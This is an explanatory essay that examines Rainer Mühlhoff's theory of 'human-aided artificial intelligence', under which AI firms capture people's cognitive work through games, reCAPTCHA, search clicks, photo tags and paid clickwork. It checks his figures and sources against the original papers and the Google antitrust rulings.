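# Rainer Mühlhoff on human-aided artificial intelligence

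## What is "human-aided artificial intelligence"?

Human-aided artificial intelligence is the German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's term for AI understood as a network in which computers and human minds each do part of the computing. He argues that commercial AI works because companies have found ways to collect human judgements in bulk, mostly from people who are busy with something else. For example, a search engine ranks pages well partly because millions of people click on some results and skip others, and Mühlhoff sees those people as a working part of the search engine.

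Mühlhoff is a philosopher and mathematician who was a postdoctoral researcher at the Technical University of Berlin when the argument appeared in English in late 2019, and who has been professor of the ethics of AI at Osnabrück University since 2021. Mühlhoff (2019) first made the argument in German, in the media-studies journal *Zeitschrift für Medienwissenschaft*. The fullest of its three versions is the English paper *Human-aided artificial intelligence* (2019), which *New Media & Society* published online in November 2019 and in print in 2020. Mühlhoff returns to the argument, with some new vocabulary, in *The Ethics of AI* (2025).

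### Learning from labelled examples

The claim concerns one branch of AI in particular. Another branch, symbolic AI, was better funded for much of the twentieth century. The philosopher John Haugeland called it "Good Old-Fashioned AI". It treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols, and its typical problems were playing chess and proving theorems. For a symbolic program to recognise a dog in a photograph, someone would have to describe a dog in terms a computer can check, for every breed, angle and kind of light.

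Deep learning replaces the written rules with an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (parameters). In supervised learning, the kind that matters here, each training example pairs an input with the right output. For example, the input might be a photograph that a person has labeled "dog". The network receives the photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each possible word, say 0.2 for "dog" and 0.7 for "rabbit". The training program compares these scores with the person's label and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the score for "dog". After the program has repeated this with enough labeled photographs, the network usually gives the right word for photographs that were not in the training set.

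These pairs are the training data. Mühlhoff also speaks of verification data, meaning human responses to the model's output. If the network labels a new photograph "rabbit" and a user corrects it, the correction exposes the error and can serve as a new training pair. When a service collects such corrections continuously, training continues while the model is in use and never quite finishes.

Either way, a person looked at the picture and supplied the word "dog." Mühlhoff uses two talks, one from 2006 and one from 2017, to examine how companies got so many of these human answers.

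### A game that labels pictures

The first talk is *Human Computation*, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University gave at Google on 26 July 2006. Von Ahn introduced the idea by comparing the more than 9 billion hours people spent playing solitaire in 2003 with the roughly 7 million hours it took to build the Empire State Building. He asked why engineers worry about wasted computer cycles but not about "wasted human cycles". He proposed treating all of humanity as one distributed processor for problems that computers could not yet solve. Human computation, in this sense, means giving people small tasks of that kind and using a program to combine their answers.

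One such problem was identifying what a picture shows. Image search then relied on file names and nearby text, and von Ahn recalled that a Google search for "dog" had once returned a rabbit and a man in a blue suit. To address this, von Ahn and a colleague, Laura Dabbish, put the ESP game online in August 2003.

Von Ahn and Dabbish set out the game's rules in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004). The server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same image. They cannot communicate, and they score when both have typed the same word. A session lasts two and a half minutes, and players earn a large bonus for agreeing on fifteen images. Mühlhoff writes that the game prompts players to describe the picture, which is slightly inaccurate because the instructions only tell them to type whatever their partner is typing. Since they share only the image, describing it is the easiest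 way to score. Each agreed word then becomes a "taboo word" for that image, so later pairs must agree on a different, usually more specific word.

Agreement between strangers also served as quality control, and it worked well. Fifteen people who had not played the game looked at twenty images with six labels each. On average, they said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and they found under 2% of the labels out of place. In the first four months, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images.

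Mühlhoff also cites a more dramatic figure, that players could label all 425 million images in Google's index within six months. This was a projection, and the sum is worth redoing. An average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish assumed 5,000 people playing 24 hours a day, which makes 2,500 pairs:

2,500 × 3.89 × 60 × 24 ≈ 14 million labels a day

At that rate, labeling every image once takes about a month, and six months yields six labels per image, or some 2.55 billion labels. The assumption had some basis, since a typical game on the big gaming sites of the time had well over 5,000 players at once. But the ESP game's four-month output, at 3.89 labels a minute per pair, corresponds to roughly four people playing at once on average. By the time of the 2006 talk, about 75,000 players had produced 15 million labels, well under 1% of the six-month projection.

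The 2019 paper correctly presents the six months as an estimate, but the 2025 book describes Google's own version of the game (Google acquired it in 2006 and renamed it Google Image Labeler) as having indexed the 425 million images in six months, at about 27 new labels a second. That rate is 425 million divided by the number of seconds in half a year, so it allows only one label per image. The 2004 projection, with six labels per image, comes to about 162 a second. A paper from 2004 also can't document what Google did with the game after 2006. The error doesn't undermine Mühlhoff's argument, because unpaid players did produce good labels, but it presents a successful experiment as an industrial-scale achievement.

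The same arithmetic does show how much work is involved. Five thousand people playing around the clock for six months would put in about 22 million hours, slightly more than the 20 million that von Ahn said it took to build the Panama Canal.

The most direct use of the labels was as a search index, since a player's word could go straight into the catalogue without any machine learning. Von Ahn even suggested that once a problem has become a good game, nobody needs to solve it in software, because the players will solve it. Mühlhoff's concept depends on the other use, in which human answers become the material for building a program. Von Ahn and Dabbish also had this use in mind. They listed training sets for machine learning among the applications, and they blamed the weakness of computer vision partly on the lack of large databases of annotated images.

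### Data as the scarce resource

Deep learning was already a large business by January 2017, when Andrew Ng spoke at Stanford's business school. Ng had founded the Google Brain research project and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In his talk, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*, he attributed almost all of AI's economic value to supervised learning and asked what could protect a company that relied on it. He thought data could, but not algorithms, because the leading groups published theirs. Baidu had trained its speech recognition on 50,000 hours of transcribed audio and was moving to 100,000. It had used 200 million images for face recognition, while researchers in the most popular academic competition worked with about 1 million. Ng had no idea how a team of five or ten people could match that.

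Companies therefore plan for data from the start. Ng described a "virtuous circle" in which a product attracts users, their use generates data, the data improve the model and so the product, and the better product attracts more users. He also spoke of often launching products to collect data and earning the revenue from a different product.

Mühlhoff concludes that training data is the only truly scarce resource, since algorithms are public and anyone can rent computing power. But Ng named two scarce resources, data and talent, and called talent the scarcer because a company can't just download an open-source package and apply it to its problem. Answering a question about chips, Ng added that computing speed also held back many AI problems. So the talk is good evidence that data was a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that it was the only one.

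Two of Ng's other claims matter to Mühlhoff because they seem to tie deep learning to human ability. The first is a rule of thumb for product managers that AI can now or soon automate anything a typical person can do with at most one second of thought. Recognising an object meets this condition, unlike predicting the stock market. Ng called the rule imperfect and gave exceptions. Programs were already better than people at guessing which advertisement someone will click on, because they can take in far more data than any person can, and engineers could automate a longer task such as driving by joining many small pieces together.

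The other claim is that progress tends to be fast until a system reaches human level and slow afterwards. Mühlhoff presents this as a curve of accuracy against the amount of training data, and infers that more data adds little beyond human level. In the transcript of the talk, however, the horizontal axis is time. Ng drew a separate graph for data, in which the performance of very large networks keeps rising. This weakens the support for Mühlhoff's conclusion that the potential of deep learning is inherently tied to human cognitive skills.

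Ng's reasons for the slowdown still offer some support. While people are better than the machine at a task, developers know that the task is feasible, can get correct answers from people, and can ask them to explain where the machine went wrong. Developers lose these aids once the machine passes human level. The second aid, getting correct answers from people, is very nearly Mühlhoff's own thesis, and it is a little surprising that the paper doesn't use it.

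### Why the two talks match

Mühlhoff's central observation is that Ng's one-second tasks are the same tasks that von Ahn had wanted to hand to people a decade earlier. He thinks this is no coincidence, and he explains why most clearly in the German article. Designers can build a task into the everyday use of a website if almost anybody can do it quickly and in passing. Such tasks therefore produce the huge stocks of human answers that supervised learning relies on. If he is right, the one-second rule describes what digital media can collect as much as what neural networks can compute.

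Histories of deep learning usually focus on hardware. Backpropagation, the standard training method, dates from 1986 but became effective only when graphics processors made large parallel computations affordable. Mühlhoff accepts this but argues that deep learning also needed media for collecting human judgements, and that it succeeded where these were already in place. In 2003, von Ahn and Dabbish had to build a special game to get their labels, and Facebook did not open to the general public until late 2006. Ten years later, people were producing usable data all day through social networks, search engines and phones, often before anyone had a purpose for it.

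Mühlhoff therefore writes that commercial AIs "do not replace human intelligence, they capture it". Capture means designing a service or a task so that people's perception, judgement or behaviour becomes input to an AI system. This makes interface design part of AI engineering. For example, a company that wants a face-recognition model has to give people a reason to put names to faces.

Two talks are weak evidence for the history of an industry, and the match between them has another possible explanation. Both speakers had seeing and hearing in mind, which people do without effort and which programmers had never managed to reduce to rules. Perhaps deep learning is simply good at perception, wherever the labels come from. Advertising is a more telling case. Ng thought that predicting clicks was possibly the most lucrative use of AI at the time. No human can do it in a second, so it doesn't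 fit the match between von Ahn's tasks and Ng's. But the data for it come entirely from watching what users do, so the capture thesis seems to hold without the one-second rule.

Mühlhoff also goes beyond naming a second condition for success. He holds that the arrangements for collecting data are part of the AI itself, so that the intelligence lies in the whole network of people and machines. That doesn't follow from the history, because AI could depend on these arrangements without including them, just as a bakery depends on farmers who aren't part of it. The stronger claim has to rest on services that continuously take in human responses, and on an account of what intelligence is, which Mühlhoff gives by contrasting "simulative" and "cybernetic" AI.

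The vocabulary of capture and labour comes from earlier work. Tiziana Terranova wrote about "free labor" in the digital economy in 2000, Christian Fuchs about labour on the internet in 2010, and Eran Fisher about the "audience labour" of social media users in 2015. These writers extend the concept of work to unpaid online activity so they can criticise it, in broadly Marxist terms, as a source of company profits. Some scholars in this tradition have compared Facebook to a digital assembly line. Mühlhoff adopts the idea and argues that the unpaid work produces the machine's competence as well as revenue, including its ability to find the dog or rank the search results.

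Von Ahn described the same arrangement more favourably, as a "symbiosis" in which people solve some problems and computers solve others. That may even be the better word for someone who plays the ESP game for fifty hours because it is fun, but it is harder to apply to someone who needs the few cents that a labelling task pays. Mühlhoff accordingly distinguishes five forms of capture by the kind of power each has over the people involved.

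## How do AI companies get cognitive work out of people?

Mühlhoff sorts the methods by why people take part. They may enjoy the task, have to finish it to get something else, do it for their friends, want a discount or need the pay. The evidence is very uneven. The strongest comes from a court case that began after he published the English paper, and the weakest is about insurance.

### Games

The ESP game is the model for capture through fun, and von Ahn's group built similar games. Peekaboom players showed where an object was in a picture, and Verbosity players supplied common-sense facts for a database. The power is mild, since players can quit at any time and many know what the game is for. Mühlhoff still calls the relation hierarchical and borrows the phrase "gamification-from-above" for games that serve someone else's purpose.

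However, little evidence suggests that the AI industry came to rely on games. Every new problem needs a new game, and most labeling is hard to make fun. Designers avoid both difficulties by attaching the task to something people already want to do.

### Trapping and tracking

Mühlhoff calls that method "trapping and tracking", and his prototypical example is reCAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is a test that keeps automated programs out of a website, traditionally by making visitors type distorted letters. Von Ahn's group saw that people were spending hundreds of thousands of hours a day on these tests, and used that effort to transcribe old books and newspapers.

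The procedure, which von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues described in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), starts with two text-recognition programs reading the same scanned page. If their readings of a word differ, or the word isn't in the dictionary, the system asks a visitor to type it along with a control word whose spelling it already has. If the visitor types the control word correctly, the system lets them through and counts their other answer as a vote. Each human answer counts as one vote, each program's reading counts as half a vote, and a spelling needs 2.5 votes to win. Two matching human answers are therefore enough if one program's reading also matches, but otherwise a third person has to give the same answer.

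On fifty articles from the *New York Times* archive, this method got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text recognition. In the first year, people solved 1.2 billion of the tests and deciphered 440 million words. The new test took about 13 seconds on average, no longer than the old kind.

Captured work can also be wasteful. After a year the system was transcribing 4 million words a day. At 2.7 tests per word and 13 seconds per test, that took roughly 40,000 hours of visitors' time a day. Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that professionals typing the same books in full, twice over, would need about 1,500 people working 40 hours a week, or about 8,600 hours a day. Nobody would organise the job this way if they had to pay for the time. But the visitors would have spent that time on some CAPTCHA anyway, so the transcription took them almost no extra time.

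Mühlhoff cites the 2008 paper for the claim that reCAPTCHA reuses people's answers as training data for industrial deep learning, but the paper describes using the answers to transcribe books. The nearest it comes to AI training is a closing remark that a similar method could perhaps tag images. Google bought reCAPTCHA the next year. In the announcement, *Teaching computers to read* (2009), von Ahn and Cathcart wrote that "crowds teach computers" to read scanned text. This sounds like machine learning, but the use they describe is again converting scans into searchable text. By 2016, however, Google's own page about reCAPTCHA listed image annotation and machine-learning datasets among its uses, so Mühlhoff was right about what reCAPTCHA had become but cited the wrong document for it.

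Mühlhoff also writes that most users of such services don't realise they are contributing. That is doubtful for the early reCAPTCHA, which carried the slogan "Stop spam, read books". Von Ahn and colleagues thought that some people minded the test less because they knew they were helping to digitise books. Mühlhoff's point about compulsion is stronger, because a visitor who wants a concert ticket has to type the words whether or not they care about old newspapers.

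Google has since promised to use the data more narrowly. In January 2026 Sheik, a Google employee, announced in *Switching Google’s role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (2026) that website owners would become the "controllers" of their visitors' data on 2 April. Under data protection law, controllers decide what the data are for, and Google, as the processor, would only follow their instructions. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that Google may use customer data only to run reCAPTCHA and keep its defences effective, and that the earlier terms already contained this limit. The wording seems to rule out training unrelated products on people's answers, though it leaves room for training the bot detector itself. If Google keeps to it, reCAPTCHA, the best-known example of trapping, no longer supplies training data for AI in general.

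### A click on Google Search

Google Search is the more important case, because the user doesn't perform any separate task. Suppose someone searches for "rabbit hutch" and clicks on the third result. According to Mühlhoff, the link first leads to a Google server, with details such as whether the person has already opened another result. The server records the click and forwards the browser to the chosen site, too quickly for anyone to notice. If the person comes back a few seconds later and tries the fourth result, Google has a sign that the third wasn't what they wanted. If they are logged in, Google can add all this to their account history.

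Google collects a user's judgement of which page was relevant without asking for it. Mühlhoff says Google has this power because the collection is invisible in the interface and most people feel they can't do without the service.

In 2019 Mühlhoff had to infer from the outside what Google did with users' clicks. The US government's antitrust case against Google, filed in 2020, produced sworn testimony about it. In 2024 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies (September 2025) repeats the earlier finding that user data is "a critical input" at every stage of the search process and directly improves quality.

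It also describes the systems that use the data. Navboost aggregates 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to receive. A larger log called Glue adds the user's location and device, everything the results page displayed, and how long the user hovered over or stayed on the page. RankEmbed is a deep-learning model that finds relevant pages even when they don't contain the words of the query. It learns from search logs and from the scores that human raters give to web pages.

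This is the strongest support for any of Mühlhoff's examples, and it comes from a source with no stake in his theory. Some details fit his account less well. He says that a search AI "never finishes training", but one witness described Navboost as "just a giant table", which is closer to a record of past choices than to a network in training. If anything, that makes Google's dependence on its users more direct. RankEmbed gives better results than earlier ranking models although Google trained it on a hundredth of the data, so better models can work with fewer clicks. Google also doesn't use clicks to pre-train its Gemini models, the base of its chatbot, because it considered doing so and decided that the benefit didn't justify it.

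The US District Court for the District of Columbia also found that Google had paid browser developers, phone manufacturers and mobile carriers billions to make it the default search engine, and that these agreements kept queries and clicks away from its rivals. Mühlhoff's description leaves out this kind of power. So the supply of clicks depended on contracts that users never saw, as well as on their habits and the design of the page.

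The court ordered Google to share, at least twice, the data behind Glue and the click data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors. Google keeps the models and the raters' scores. It filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). In May the judge declined, for the time being, to suspend the order because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex (2026). Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the order survives, it will be an unusually direct test of how much of a search engine's quality comes from its users, because rivals will get the clicks without the rest of Google's search engine.

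### Photo tags

On Facebook, people tagged friends in photos for social reasons. A tag sent the friend a notification, which could start a conversation. It also gave Facebook a face paired with a name, the kind of example that supervised learning needs. Yet interface researchers had noted in 2007 that people mostly avoided annotating their photos, and in 2010 Facebook announced a feature that suggested names. Mühlhoff calls this kind of power an "exploit", a hacker's word for using a loophole to turn a system to a new purpose. Here the loophole is people's wish to acknowledge their friends and to belong.

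Facebook trained its face-recognition system, DeepFace, on 4.4 million labeled images of 4,030 people, taken from Facebook, according to the 2014 paper that introduced the system. Facebook had over a billion members, so almost none of them appeared in this training set. Tags of the other members were still useful, because a model that can tell faces apart needs a labeled picture of a particular person before it can name them.

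In 2017 Facebook began to notify people when it recognised them in an untagged photo. They could add their name, stay untagged, or reply that they weren't in the picture. Facebook presented this as a privacy feature. Mühlhoff observes that people who add their name and people who stay untagged both confirm that the system was right, while people who reply that they aren't in the picture report an error. Every answer can therefore serve as verification data.

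Mühlhoff infers from the box's design that Facebook built it for that reason, and he cites no internal document. He wrote in the 2019 paper that the box "obviously serves another purpose" than privacy, but "presumably", the word he uses in the 2025 book, is better. Privacy may also have been a real purpose, since people can't object to a photo they don't know about.

In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people, citing public concern and unclear regulation. People were as willing as ever to tag their friends, so the design of the interface was not enough to sustain this form of capture.

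### Discounts for data

Some health insurers offer discounts to customers who wear a fitness tracker or log their meals, and some car insurers offer them to drivers who install a device that records where and how they drive. The insurer compares the recordings with medical records or accident claims, learns which patterns go with high costs, and uses them to set prices. Mühlhoff describes this kind of power as a nudge, a push towards one choice that leaves the others open. Customers weigh their own discount and overlook that their data also help the insurer grade everybody else.

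He relies on a single book for all this, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), and doesn't say how common such schemes are or how much they change anyone's premium. The argument itself also has a problem, which he partly sees. The trackers count as human-aided AI only if the customers do some of the computing. He answers that each driver's record can be compared with every other driver's, which refines the classification, but he grants that this contribution may seem indirect.

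It is hard to see a driver who often brakes hard at night as computing anything for an insurer. A device measures the braking, the insurer's computers compare drivers, and accident claims show whether the pattern is dangerous. The driver hasn't judged anything on the insurer's behalf. If supplying the data counted as computing, patients in a drug trial would be computing the drug's effect, and the people whose deaths were recorded in the mortality tables that life insurers have used since the eighteenth century would have computed those tables.

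The same device could capture a driver's skill if the data went to a company building self-driving cars. The company's model would use the driver's braking as the correct response to a car pulling out, and learn to reproduce it. This suggests that behaviour counts as cognitive work when it contains a judgement that the system takes over. Clicking on a search result and tagging a photo both meet this test. The driving recorded by insurance trackers doesn't, although it is still captured. Mühlhoff may well be right to worry about what the trackers do to people with bad scores, but that worry concerns surveillance rather than cognitive work.

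### Clickwork

Paid clickwork is an almost literal case of computing with people. Amazon built Mechanical Turk to clean up its product catalogue, for example by finding duplicate entries, and opened it to the public in 2005. Companies and researchers use it to post small tasks that take a few seconds and pay a few cents. They can post them from within a computer program, using a command that looks much like any other. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Mühlhoff quotes, wrote that this "allows you to think of the people as software components".

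Mühlhoff gives an example, adapted from work by Greg Little and colleagues, of a program that produces a sorted list of fifty Berlin tourist sights. A computer has no view on whether the Reichstag is more worth visiting than the zoo. But a sorting program needs only one thing from outside, namely which of two items should come first. Each time it reaches such a comparison, it can post the question to Mechanical Turk and wait for a person to answer. Comparing every pair would take

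50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 questions

An efficient sorting method skips most of them. If people prefer the Reichstag to the zoo and the zoo to the television tower, the program places the Reichstag above the tower without asking. The usual estimate for such a method is

50 × log₂ 50 ≈ 282 questions

At two cents each, the list costs $5.64 instead of $24.50, but the saving depends on consistent answers. Workers have different tastes, and they may well prefer the Reichstag to the zoo, the zoo to the tower and the tower to the Reichstag. The final order then depends on which pairs the program happened to send them. A careful programmer would pay several people to answer each question.

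The best historical case is ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began in 2007. They took nouns from a lexical database, searched the web for matching pictures, and paid Mechanical Turk workers to confirm which ones showed the object. Nearly 50,000 workers in 167 countries took part. In 2012 a neural network trained on about 1.2 million of the images won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and people in the field commonly date the deep-learning boom from that result. This supports Mühlhoff's view that deep learning needed a way to collect human judgements as well as fast chips. However, the labels came from people who knew they were working and were paid, which counts against his emphasis on everyday use. Everyday use did supply many of the pictures, which people had put online for their own reasons.

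People do clickwork because they need the money. Mühlhoff writes that a clickwork platform "converts economic power differentials into computing power", meaning that companies can buy judgements cheaply because the people who supply them have few better options. Most workers on Mechanical Turk in the 2010s lived in the United States, with India second, so the paper is wrong to say that they live mostly in the Global South. The 2025 book is more accurate because it also includes poorer people in rich countries.

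Content moderation is the harshest example. A post usually goes online at once, and moderators see it only if a user reports it or a classifier (a model that sorts posts into allowed and forbidden) is unsure about it. The moderator's decision settles the case and can also become training data for the classifier. Users who report posts are doing unpaid work that the company captures, and their reports help determine what the paid moderators have to look at.

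Mühlhoff's paper gives a "conservative" estimate of more than 100,000 moderators worldwide, and his book gives several tens of thousands for a single platform such as Facebook. The paper's estimate was already old when it was published. Mühlhoff says it is 14 times the number of Facebook employees, which implies a staff of about 7,000. That fits 2014, the year of the *Wired* article he cites, but Facebook had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019. The book's figure may be too high, since Facebook said around 2020 that it had about 15,000 content reviewers, among some 35,000 people working on safety and security.

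Users report the worst material, so moderators see a concentrated selection of it, such as child abuse, animal torture and war footage. Journalists and researchers have documented post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators. Mühlhoff points out that this harm doesn't appear in the accounts of the companies that use their work.

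## Why does Mühlhoff call AI an apparatus of power?

The five forms of capture show that AI companies depend on people. Mühlhoff draws the stronger conclusion that each captured person becomes "a functional part of that machine". He supports this with an account of where intelligence is located and an account of power that explains why people keep participating.

### Two pictures of intelligence

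In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each in a separate room, and tries to work out which is which. If the interrogator can't tell, the machine passes. Mühlhoff points out that this set-up treats intelligence as something inside the machine, behind a closed door, and that the only evidence for it is that the machine's answers resemble a person's.

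In 2019, Mühlhoff used the name "simulative AI" for the view that intelligence is located inside a machine and is shown by its resemblance to human intelligence. He renamed it "genius AI" in 2025. People readily accept this view. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA mostly turned whatever someone typed into a question. His secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

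Mühlhoff uses the term "cybernetic AI" for intelligence spread over people and machines that are joined by feedback loops. A search engine is an example. The software runs on Google's computers, but the judgement that a page is useful comes from the people who clicked on it. These people are part of the system, unlike the person in Turing's game, who faces the machine and compares it with a human being.

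The contrast is about how people and machines relate, regardless of the algorithm, so one system can fit both descriptions. Mühlhoff wrote in 2019 that the switch to deep learning had meant abandoning simulation. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a deep-learning system that people judge by typing to it and reading its answers, much as in Turing's game. The historical claim therefore looks wrong, but the distinction still works as two ways of looking at one system. Mühlhoff takes roughly this view in his 2025 book, where he presents human-aided AI as a way to analyse any AI system rather than as one kind of AI.

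### Are users parts of the system?

Mühlhoff writes that the computation behind a search happens partly on chips and partly in human brains, because the ranking constantly needs users' judgements. But this shows only that the system depends on users.

Philosophers know the problem from a dispute about the mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. On their view, the notebook helps Otto think but isn't part of his mind.

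Adams and Aizawa's objection applies directly to Mühlhoff. But even Clark and Chalmers's less strict test is not enough to support his view. Google's ranking systems use the record of past clicks as Otto uses his notebook, and that record is on Google's servers. The ranking would work just as well if some of the people who clicked had since died.

Mühlhoff's best reply is that we should look beyond a single search. New pages appear and the news changes what people mean by a query, so the ranking becomes outdated without new clicks. If "the AI" means the whole process of keeping results relevant, human reactions are a regular step in it. He finds a similar idea in Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. Wiener thought that the brain alone couldn't explain the most characteristic activities of the nervous system, because they run from the nerves to the muscles and back through the senses.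 It is reasonable to count users' reactions as part of the AI, but one could equally say that Google maintains its search engine with a steady supply of human judgement.

The claim is most convincing for clickwork. The program that sorts Berlin's tourist sights stops at each comparison until someone answers, so the worker carries out a step of the computation. The claim is least convincing for an image classifier that learned from paid labels and now runs offline on a phone, because people helped build it but have no part in its operation. Mühlhoff applies the same formula to both cases despite this large difference.

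Fortunately for him, his moral criticism doesn't depend on the answer. A bakery can cheat its farmers without containing them.

### A loop that runs both ways

Cybernetics is the study of control through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the target and switches the heating on or off. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on a harder case, anti-aircraft guns that had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived. Pilots swerve to avoid being hit, but their training and the limits of their bodies make some manoeuvres more likely than others, so a machine could predict them statistically. Mühlhoff regards targeted advertising as a descendant of this work.

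In commercial AI, feedback runs in both directions between the service and its users. A video service suggests a video and registers whether the person watches, skips or shares it. It uses these reactions to correct its predictions, which determine what the person sees next. This may gradually change what they like, and their new tastes produce new data. Mühlhoff calls this steering "control", in the engineer's sense of constant measurement and small adjustments rather than orders. Control has to leave people some freedom, because a service that completely determined what they watched would get no information from their choices.

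A thermostat keeps a room at a temperature that someone has set. In Mühlhoff's examples, the company sets the target for its users as a mass. An advertising system meets that target if more people click overall, even if it is wrong about many of them. So the loop can work very well for the company while treating particular people badly.

Predictions can also help make themselves true. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because software predicts that she will abuse drugs. Being out of work may then make her more likely to do so. Mühlhoff calls this effect "performative". The mechanism is plausible, but his chapter on it gives no measurement of how often the effect occurs or how large it is.

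His use of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, shows why measurements matter. The news organisation ProPublica examined 7,214 defendants in Florida. Among those who didn't reoffend, the program had rated 45% of the Black defendants as high-risk, but only 23% of the white ones. Mühlhoff attributes the imbalance to missing feedback. Courts find out when people who were wrongly released reoffend, but people who were wrongly kept in prison can't show that they wouldn't have reoffended. This problem affects any system of this kind, but ProPublica could only calculate those percentages because it knew which defendants hadn't reoffended. Much of the feedback was therefore available, so its absence can't fully explain the imbalance.

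### How interfaces shape willing users

Mühlhoff uses the French philosopher Michel Foucault's concept of an "apparatus" to explain why people so reliably search, tag and watch without being ordered to. Foucault used the term (*dispositif*, or "dispositive" in the 2019 paper) for an arrangement of technologies, habits, institutions and ideas through which power works. He saw power as running through everyday relations and shaping what people want and find normal, rather than as a possession that some people have and others lack. An apparatus lasts because the people in it sustain it through actions they experience as free. Mühlhoff concludes that AI companies need users with suitable habits as much as they need chips, and that interface design helps produce those habits.

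Some of this design influences people as they make a choice. In 2011, Google showed users a box at login asking for their phone number, supposedly to secure the account. They could decline, but only through a link that said "Click here", in small grey print far down the box. Companies can use an A/B test to find out which layout works best. The server randomly shows each visitor one of two versions and records what they do. If 30% of visitors give their number in one version and 45% in the other, the company keeps the second. Visitors don't know they are in an experiment.

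Other effects build up over years. Mühlhoff compares a microwave with two dials, for power and time, to one with buttons for fish, pasta and popcorn. Each button sets the power and time from a recipe the owner never sees. He thinks that digital devices increasingly work like the second microwave, and that people therefore learn to treat them as agents to ask rather than tools to operate. He calls this trend "digital counter-enlightenment". It would also help explain why people find genius AI so believable.

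Mühlhoff argues that design produces preferences as well as serving them, which is his answer to the objection that people may just like a microwave's popcorn button. His best evidence is photo tagging, which users had avoided until Facebook made it a habit. His comparison of microwave designs is weaker evidence, because he doesn't show that their owners think differently.

### Turning power into computing

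Mühlhoff condenses the argument into three theses:

1. Most commercial AI relies on business models that build users into computing networks and exploit their cognitive abilities.
2. Developers tend to turn machine-learning problems into interface-design problems, as Facebook did with photo tags.
3. Human-aided AI converts differences in power into computing power.

The power thesis is close to literal for clickwork. A company with $1,000 can buy 10,000 human judgements at ten cents each, or 50,000 at two cents. If it can pay two cents because the workers have no better option, their weak position gives it five times as much computing. It is harder to say what power the company converts into computing when someone plays a game or looks up a recipe. Foucault's idea of power covers almost any influence of one party on another, so under that definition the thesis could hardly be false. Mühlhoff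 does separate the "subordination" of clickworkers from the softer power that works through design and habit, but only with subordination is it obvious how much computing a company gains from its power.

The word "exploit" also needs a defence, because clicking on a search result takes no extra effort and gives people what they came for. Mühlhoff is wary of "digital labour" as a catch-all term, though he also describes companies as exploiting everyday online behaviour as a new form of labour. Clicking could still involve exploitation even if it isn't labour and users benefit from it. A sweatshop worker may be better off with the job than without it, and the owner may still be taking unfair advantage. But whether users are exploited then depends on what a fair exchange would be. Mühlhoff doesn't set out a standard, and free search in return for clicks may well be fair.

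Mühlhoff's better answer is that the individual bargain is the wrong thing to examine. He argues that users are both victims and beneficiaries, and that the data they hand over also help companies sort other people, who made no bargain.

In 2023 the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli proposed a similar theory, defining AI as a project to capture the knowledge that people express in their behaviour and encode it in models. Mühlhoff agrees about capture but says that AI captures skills, which are more basic than knowledge. For example, people can recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how. The two views are closer than he suggests, because Pasquinelli also means knowledge that people show in what they do. The difference still matters, because a company that has encoded someone's knowledge in a model may no longer need that person, whereas Mühlhoff's working definition of AI requires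 continued access to people's skills. His definition therefore makes a stronger claim, which later developments can more easily disprove.

Mühlhoff takes from work on digital colonialism the idea that companies treat data as a natural resource. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare this with the seizure of land from people who had not thought of it as private property until it was gone. Danielle Coleman gives an example with a direct link to colonial history, Facebook's Free Basics service, which partnered with mobile providers in 32 African countries. Where most people could not afford general internet access, Facebook was free and became effectively the whole internet for many, who had little chance of avoiding its data collection.

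Mühlhoff extends the idea of colonialism to users everywhere, including wealthy ones, which strains the comparison. A family that loses its land can no longer farm it, whereas a person whose click Google has recorded still has the search result but lacks control over the record and a share of the money it earns. Mühlhoff acknowledges that the forms of power differ greatly, from persuasive design to economic dependence, but calling them all "colonialism" makes them sound more alike than they are.

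### Could the view be wrong?

If human-aided AI is a way of analysing any AI system, no system could count against it. Mühlhoff seems comfortable with this in places. In the manifesto that closes the book, he writes that people should favour this kind of view because it opens up criticism, and not because it is "truer". Yet in the chapter on human-aided AI he presents it as a statement about "the essence of AI". These positions conflict, because if the view is only a useful way of looking at AI, he can't use it to show that someone who locates intelligence inside the machine is mistaken.

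The best defence of the approach is to judge it by the specific claims it leads to. It drew attention to Google's use of clicks years before a court described the same dependence from sworn testimony, and that claim could have turned out false. The claim that AI systems need continued human input would also be false if a system learned and kept working without it. The approach is useful if it keeps leading to testable claims that prove correct, but each claim needs its own evidence.

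### What follows for ethics

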